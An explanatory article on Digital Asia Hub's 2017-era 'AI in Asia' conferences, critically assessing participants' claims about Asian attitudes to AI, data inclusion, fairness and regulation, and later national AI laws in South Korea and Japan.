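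The other story was about a Japanese participant who explained why people felt comfortable with robots and AI at home. According to the Internet Governance Forum captions, he said "we really don't want immigrants". He said people would rather trust a machine that spoke Japanese and shared their culture than have foreigners do the jobs Japan could no longer fill. Others were shocked that he had said this aloud, but he insisted it was true. Jayaram called it "a real Eureka moment for a lot of us".

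The funeral shows that some owners were very attached to their robots. But owners who kept a robot dog for years and then took it to a temple do not represent Japan as a whole. The ceremony also does not necessarily mean that they saw the robots as companions, since Japanese temples have long held memorial services for dolls and worn-out sewing needles. To show that the attachment is distinctively Japanese or Asian, researchers would have to compare these owners with Aibo owners elsewhere.

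The remark about immigrants is even weaker evidence. It was one man's theory about what millions of people wanted, and people in the room objected at least to his saying it. He may have been right about some of them. A survey could test this by asking people whether they would prefer a robot or a foreign carer, and whether those who object most to immigration are also keenest on robots. In 2019 the Japanese government introduced a new visa for foreign workers in industries with labour shortages, including nursing care, which does not fit his theory neatly.

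Jayaram's retelling may also be unreliable. If the captions are accurate, she said in the same talk that people in Hong Kong and Japan were not having children "largely because of companion robots". She gave no evidence for this, and Japan's birth rate had been low since the 1970s, long before such robots were on sale. She was speaking informally, and the stories are best treated as hypotheses from the conference.

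### "Beneficial AI" and "Human First"

Jayaram also told the forum that she disliked the term "beneficial AI", because it implied that there was a lot of evil AI as well. She pointed out that nobody talks about "copyright for good", although copyright can do harm. Her objection also applies to "AI for Social Good", the title of her Tokyo conference. People who use "beneficial AI" could reply that the term describes an aim. They think AI could turn out well or badly, and that the good outcome will take work.

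Takahashi drew a different lesson from organizing the symposium. In *AI/Robots*, a page on her blog, she wrote that AI is a tool for human aims, so people should decide what kind of society they want before asking what AI can do for it. She summed this up as a shift from "AI first" to "Human First", and still credited the Waseda conference with the idea in her slides *Human First Innovation* (Takahashi, 2019).

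This is sensible advice for companies looking for uses for a new technology. It leaves open which humans come first when their interests conflict, as a bank's and a loan applicant's may. It also assumes that AI will remain a tool that does what people decide. Researchers who worry about advanced AI doubt this will happen by default, and they were much more prominent at two other meetings in Tokyo that autumn.

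### The October meetings

The AI and Society Symposium took place on 10 and 11 October 2017. According to Synced's *Tokyo* (2017), its aims included connecting academic research and business applications with concerns about safety. Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, spoke about research problems in her field. In *Tokyo AI & Society Symposium* (2017), she recalled that her panel discussed whether long-term problems were a distraction from near-term ones and concluded that both deserved work. The panel also thought that general insights from making current systems safe were more likely to carry over to advanced AI than the technical details. Most people she met were more interested in near-term ethics but curious about the long term.

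Beneficial AI Tokyo followed on 12 October. The organizers were an AI centre at the University of Tokyo, the Japanese company Araya and two research centres at Cambridge, one of which studies risks to human survival. The University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* lists topics including aligning AI with human values, avoiding an arms race between great powers, and whether near-term choices could have long-term consequences. Participants also discussed bias, privacy and the needs of the world's poorest people, and endorsed a statement on cooperation.

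The March programme had no panel on long-term risk, although *Ethically Aligned Design* had a section on very advanced AI. The difference between the March and October programmes probably had more to do with the organizers than with any change of opinion in Japan. Matsuo and Gal were on both programmes, and Gal also helped organize Beneficial AI Tokyo. But the Cambridge centres already worked on long-term risk, while the Hub and its partners were mainly interested in how people would use and govern the AI they expected soon.

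## Findings, publications and later events

### The promised white paper

Between the Seoul and Tokyo conferences, Digital Asia Hub promised to release a white paper on AI in Asia after the series ended. The paper was still planned in December 2017, nine months after the Tokyo conference, when Jayaram told the Internet Governance Forum that the Hub was "going to produce a report" summarizing the discussions.

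The Hub seems to have expected to finish its reports sooner. Jayaram and Chan (2017) originally proposed to present findings from "our 2 reports" at the forum session, but in the updated description they wrote of "2 projects".

Searches under several titles found no white paper or summary report. The menu on Digital Asia Hub's *Publications* (2018) lists four titles: a collection of science fiction, a series of short books about online platforms and two publications on digital life after the pandemic. The Hub's page about the AI events of 2016 to 2019, where readers would expect a link to a white paper, doesn't have one. The Hub may have circulated a draft privately or published a paper under an unexpected name.

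### What Jayaram reported in Geneva

The fullest public statement of the findings came at the Internet Governance Forum session on 20 December 2017, which 50 to 60 people attended. The main records of the session are the live captions, which garble many names, and an official report that Jayaram wrote because the note-taker was absent. An outside rapporteur's short account supports the main points.

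Jayaram summarized the conferences, and six panelists then spoke. Park had taken part in Seoul and Danit Gal was on the Tokyo programme, but the panelists mostly discussed their own countries and research, so their arguments are not findings of the series.

According to the Internet Governance Forum captions, Jayaram said participants at the conferences had given so many hopeful examples that the organizers "almost had to remind them to be worried" about privacy and security. The examples included diagnosing crop disease from photographs of rice plants, managing typhoons, insuring people against natural disasters and letting pupils learn at their own pace. She said the participants, whom she didn't consider arrogant, wanted the technology to work and assumed that a lawyer or philosopher would deal with the problems later.

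She also reported less fear of losing jobs to AI and more openness to working with it, partly because ageing societies expected to have too few workers. But she added that some jobs would disappear, and that automation might affect Asia differently because so many people there work informally.

Another theme was familiarity with non-human minds, which she illustrated with the Seoul keynote about spirits and gods. She also recalled a demonstration of AI therapists made in Japan. People found it easier to tell a machine their secrets because they did not feel judged, even though the machine, unlike a person, would store everything. This is weak evidence of an Asian attitude, since Americans confided in ELIZA, a very simple MIT chatbot, in the 1960s.

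Jayaram's most useful point was that people can be harmed both by being missing from data and by being included in it. Many people in Asia produce little digital data, so systems trained without them may serve them badly. If a bank has no records of lending to poor villagers, for example, its software may reject them as unknown risks. But if the bank's records reflect years of discrimination against them, the software may discriminate too.

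All of this was one organizer's impression of three conferences. She gave no numbers, so readers cannot tell whether most participants, or only the most memorable ones, were relaxed about jobs.

### Who is in the data, and who controls it

Vidushi Marda, of the free-expression group Article 19, argued that Western worries about data did not fit India, citing Aadhaar, the country's biometric identity scheme. She said Westerners ask how others are using their data, while Indians were asking the government to include them, because being in the database made them visible to a state that might help them.

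That contrast is too simple, because many people probably wanted both to receive benefits and to limit what officials could do with their fingerprints. Four months earlier, India's Supreme Court had ruled that privacy is a fundamental right, in a case that a retired judge had brought against Aadhaar.

Jac sm Kee, a Malaysian who ran the women's rights programme at the Association for Progressive Communications, said that data collectors may leave out women and queer people, exaggerate how deviant they are or represent them wrongly. She said Malaysia's identity cards recorded race and gender in a form that people could not realistically change. Her point complicates Marda's, because being in the database does not help someone whose entry is wrong.

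Elonnai Hickok, of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, had been studying Indian health start-ups. These companies struggled to get Indian medical data, so they built prototypes with American or British data. Hospitals became more willing to share records after seeing the prototypes. The companies had to retrain their systems for Indian patients, using records that sometimes came as photographs of doctors' notes.

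The Hub had asked whether missing legal safeguards gave Asian companies an advantage. India had few rules against sharing medical data, yet these start-ups still lacked data they could use. Some had begun writing their own design guidelines, and they wanted standard ones. They complained that hospitals asked for clinical trials, which they thought suited drugs better than software. But the hospitals had good reason, since a tool can work well on stored records and still not help patients.

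Park was more concerned about who controls data. He argued that AI programs can be copied and shared, so the scarce resource is the data needed to train them. He called for "data socialism", in which people have more or less equal access to that data, and hoped this would limit unemployment and inequality. Many Asian countries were still writing their data protection laws. Park wanted them to exempt publicly available information, as he said India, Singapore and Australia already did, so that anyone could use it for AI.

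One problem with his proposal is that public information can still be personal. The American company Clearview AI built a face-recognition service from billions of photographs it found online, and a broad exemption would make that kind of business easier to defend. Another problem is that companies with equal access to data would still have very unequal computing power and engineering staff.

Jake Lucchi of Google said Asian researchers could build their own systems with TensorFlow, the company's free machine-learning software, and its public collections of images and speech. These are useful, but this is a more limited form of sharing than Park's, because Google chooses what to release. Park thought the data belonged to everyone who had helped create it.

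### Marda on the limits of transparency

Marda also doubted that transparency would make AI fair. Citizens can demand explanations from a government under constitutional law, but they have weaker claims on a company. Publishing an algorithm may reveal little, because a machine-learning system derives its rules from data. People also usually ask for transparency only after something has gone wrong.

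She preferred "scrutability", which means designing systems from the start so that people can examine and explain them. The standard would vary by use and would be high in court. She also suggested norms about which personal characteristics a system should not take into account.

An audience member raised the difficult case of software that looks for violent extremists online. The categories are politically contested, and the characteristics that designers ought to exclude may be the ones the authorities want to find. Governments also often leave this work to companies, which have fewer duties to explain themselves. The session was nearly over, and Marda did not get to reply. Scrutability could expose such a conflict, but someone would still have to decide whether the search was legitimate.

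Defining fairness was another obstacle. Jayaram cited a Princeton computer scientist who had heard 21 definitions at a conference. Lawyers can accept several definitions, but a programmer has to pick one. Lucchi said people disagreed about whether software should be neutral or should correct for existing discrimination, and about who should decide.

### Arms races and economic growth

Gal, who was at Peking University, objected to describing AI as an "arms race" between the United States and China. She thought the term encouraged people to assume that one country's gain was another's loss, and to ignore everyone else. She expected technologies built from the same code to diverge as countries used them for different purposes. One of her examples was a talking toy that kept Chinese children company and taught them English while their parents worked. She said local parents might find the toy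 utopian, while Westerners might find it dystopian.

The label can make competition between the two governments worse, even if they were already competing without it. If each believes that the other will cut corners on safety to win, each has more reason to do so itself.

Kee said that in Malaysia, talk of economic development was often shorthand for "let's not talk about human rights". This suggests that the Hub had posed a false choice between a competitive advantage and a regulatory gap, because if officials believe that weak safeguards help the economy, they have a reason to leave the gap open.

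### Was there a distinct Asian view?

The panel gave little support to the idea of a single Asian view. Gal described Chinese companies with huge amounts of data and computing power, while Hickok described Indian start-ups borrowing data from abroad. Kee joked that China was "not even Asia". Jayaram noted in the official report for the Internet Governance Forum that approaches to data varied widely even within countries.

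Several of the supposedly Asian traits also have other explanations. Weak data protection and the hope of skipping stages of development are common in Africa and Latin America, and Italy also has an ageing population. Because the Hub held all three conferences in Asia, it had no comparison group. Its narrower claim, that Western stories dominate the discussion of AI and often fit Asia badly, is easier to defend because it could be true even if people in Asia disagree with one another.

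Findings presented at a later forum panel, which the Hub did not organize, were similar. According to Digital Watch's *WS #205 Contextualising Fairness* (2024), Yik Chan Chin of Beijing Normal University presented a two-year project that included about 75 interviews with experts. Although the researchers had set out to study differences, they found that most countries accepted similar core principles but explained them through different narratives. Chinese accounts of fairness emphasized harmony and people's social roles, while Western ones emphasized individual autonomy.

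On the same panel, Tejaswita Kharel of National Law University Delhi pointed out that bias tests designed around American problems can miss caste, which matters in India and some neighbouring countries. A developer can act on this much more easily than on a general claim about Asian culture, by checking whether a system treats people of different castes differently.

### The June 2017 workshop in Seoul

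The best written record of a Hub-related AI event from this period covers the Berkman Klein Center's Seoul workshop of 23 June 2017, which was not part of the series. The 35 participants came from the United States and seven Asian countries and territories, including Israel and Taiwan. The Center summarized the discussion in an internal draft memo that is now public. The memo does not name who expressed each opinion, because the organizers had promised not to identify speakers.

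The memo conflicts with Jayaram's impression that people were relaxed about jobs. Unemployment was one of the most frequent topics, and participants discussed whether companies should slow automation to give society time to adjust. The two events had different participants, and people can welcome AI as a colleague while fearing that it will replace them. Still, the AI in Asia series does not support the claim that Asians did not worry about losing work.

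Participants' main concern was an "AI Divide" between people who had data and understood AI and those who did not. The divide existed even inside technology companies. Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had surveyed more than 3,000 of its employees and found a large gap in knowledge. Countries were divided too. South Koreans said their country did not have enough data for AI, while large Chinese companies shared theirs with research institutions. This sharing helped research but could also concentrate power in a few companies. Some Asian researchers had a language advantage, because many in China and Japan could read American research while few Americans could read theirs.

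The participants proposed:

- a global repository of AI research, or a network of researchers and institutions;
- short courses for executives and other decision-makers;
- free online courses for the public;
- more workshops of the same kind.

The proposals were reasonable ways to spread knowledge, but they would do little to change who owns the data or the computers. They suited the attending universities, which already ran courses and workshops. Participants also saw a need for a global framework or body to govern AI, but did not specify any rules for it.

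### Later events and publications

At the December 2017 forum, Jayaram announced that the Hub planned to produce AI case studies from Asia, essays on non-Western visions of the future and a "cookbook" of recipes for good AI policy. It also planned events in India, Indonesia and either Singapore or New Zealand. The case studies and the cookbook do not appear in the Hub's publications menu.

In 2018 the Hub and the Berkman Klein Center held another workshop in Hong Kong, again with 35 experts, mostly from the Asia-Pacific region and the United States. According to the Berkman Klein Center, their main conclusion was that people should measure AI's effects on society as well as its market. Counting patents or investment, for example, does not show whether a medical AI system has helped anyone. They also concluded that everyone should keep trying ways to build trust, despite disagreeing about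 the best one.

The essays on the future may have become *Drones and Dreams*, the Hub's fiction collection from a two-day writing workshop it ran in Singapore in December 2018. Amy Johnson, who had been due to co-lead the closing exercise in Tokyo, designed the workshop and edited the collection. She writes in the introduction that the workshop was open to anyone who wanted to speculate about AI, including people who were neither writers nor technologists. The collection's subjects include encryption by scent, cryptocurrency for the dead and self-driving cars that follow Vedic principles.

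Johnson and the Berkman Klein Center's *Drones & Dreams* (2019) both described the workshop as part of the "AI in Asia series". The Hub had evidently begun to use the name for all its AI events, not only the three conferences.

Digital Asia Hub planned to launch the book at FAT/Asia, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency at the University of Hong Kong on 11 and 12 January 2019. The conference was the Hub's regional version of an established academic series and covered only developments and research from Asia. The agenda (Digital Asia Hub, 2018) included a session on mapping open problems in the region, which was similar to the Hub's original aim of identifying research topics.

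### The Hub's grant and the 2022 evaluation

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative helped to pay for FAT/Asia. In their 2022 evaluation of the Initiative, Etulain and colleagues put the Hub's total grant at $100,000, out of about $23 million for 39 grantees. The two anchor institutions together received about $14.5 million. The Hub used its money for workshops, policy roundtables, research meetings on developing countries and a summer school on disinformation with the Brazilian institute ITS Rio. The evaluators also listed a public exhibition of AI art. If they meant the 2016 show in Hong Kong, they were wrong to credit the Initiative, because it did not yet exist.

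The evaluators found that only six grantees, or 15%, were outside the United States, with two each in South America, the United Kingdom and Asia. They seem to have overlooked the University of Regina in Canada, which received $275,000 and would raise the share to 18%. The money was even more concentrated. The two Asian grantees were apparently the Hub and Tattle, an Indian group that builds tools for fact-checkers. Each received $100,000, together less than 1% of the total. The evaluators concluded that the Initiative could have done more, given its international ambitions.

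The evaluators did not credit the Hub with changing any law or policy. Nearly all their examples of influence on national and local governments came from North America and Europe. They may have missed some influence, because they relied heavily on what grantees reported, and only eight of the 37 they surveyed replied. Jayaram told them in an interview that the Hub had not really seen anyone else comparing trends across the region when it started, and that other organizations valued it for connecting people and drawing attention to their work.

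### The Hub today, and the new AI laws

Digital Asia Hub now lists AI in Asia among its past projects. Its active projects include work on digital infrastructure and the future of work. In July 2023 it hosted the Chinese Internet Research Conference in Chiang Mai, Thailand. As of August 2026, the newest posts in its website's archive were from August 2023, but it may have continued its work without posting.

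Two of the three places that hosted the conferences have since passed national AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Companies must tell people when they are using generative AI, and must manage risks and provide human oversight for "high-impact" systems, such as those used in health care or loan decisions. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. It has no fines, but it asks companies to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harmful uses and issue guidance.

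In the Hub's terms, South Korea has treated missing safeguards more as a gap to fill. Japan has kept to the non-binding approach its communications ministry favoured in 2017. There is no evidence that the AI in Asia series influenced either law.

The laws show what legislators believed about safeguards and innovation, and they may have been wrong. South Korea's fines are also so small that a large company could ignore them, so its law may be closer to Japan's than it looks. A better test would be whether South Korean start-ups fall behind Japanese ones in the fields where only South Korea has binding rules, and whether South Korean patients and borrowers are any safer.
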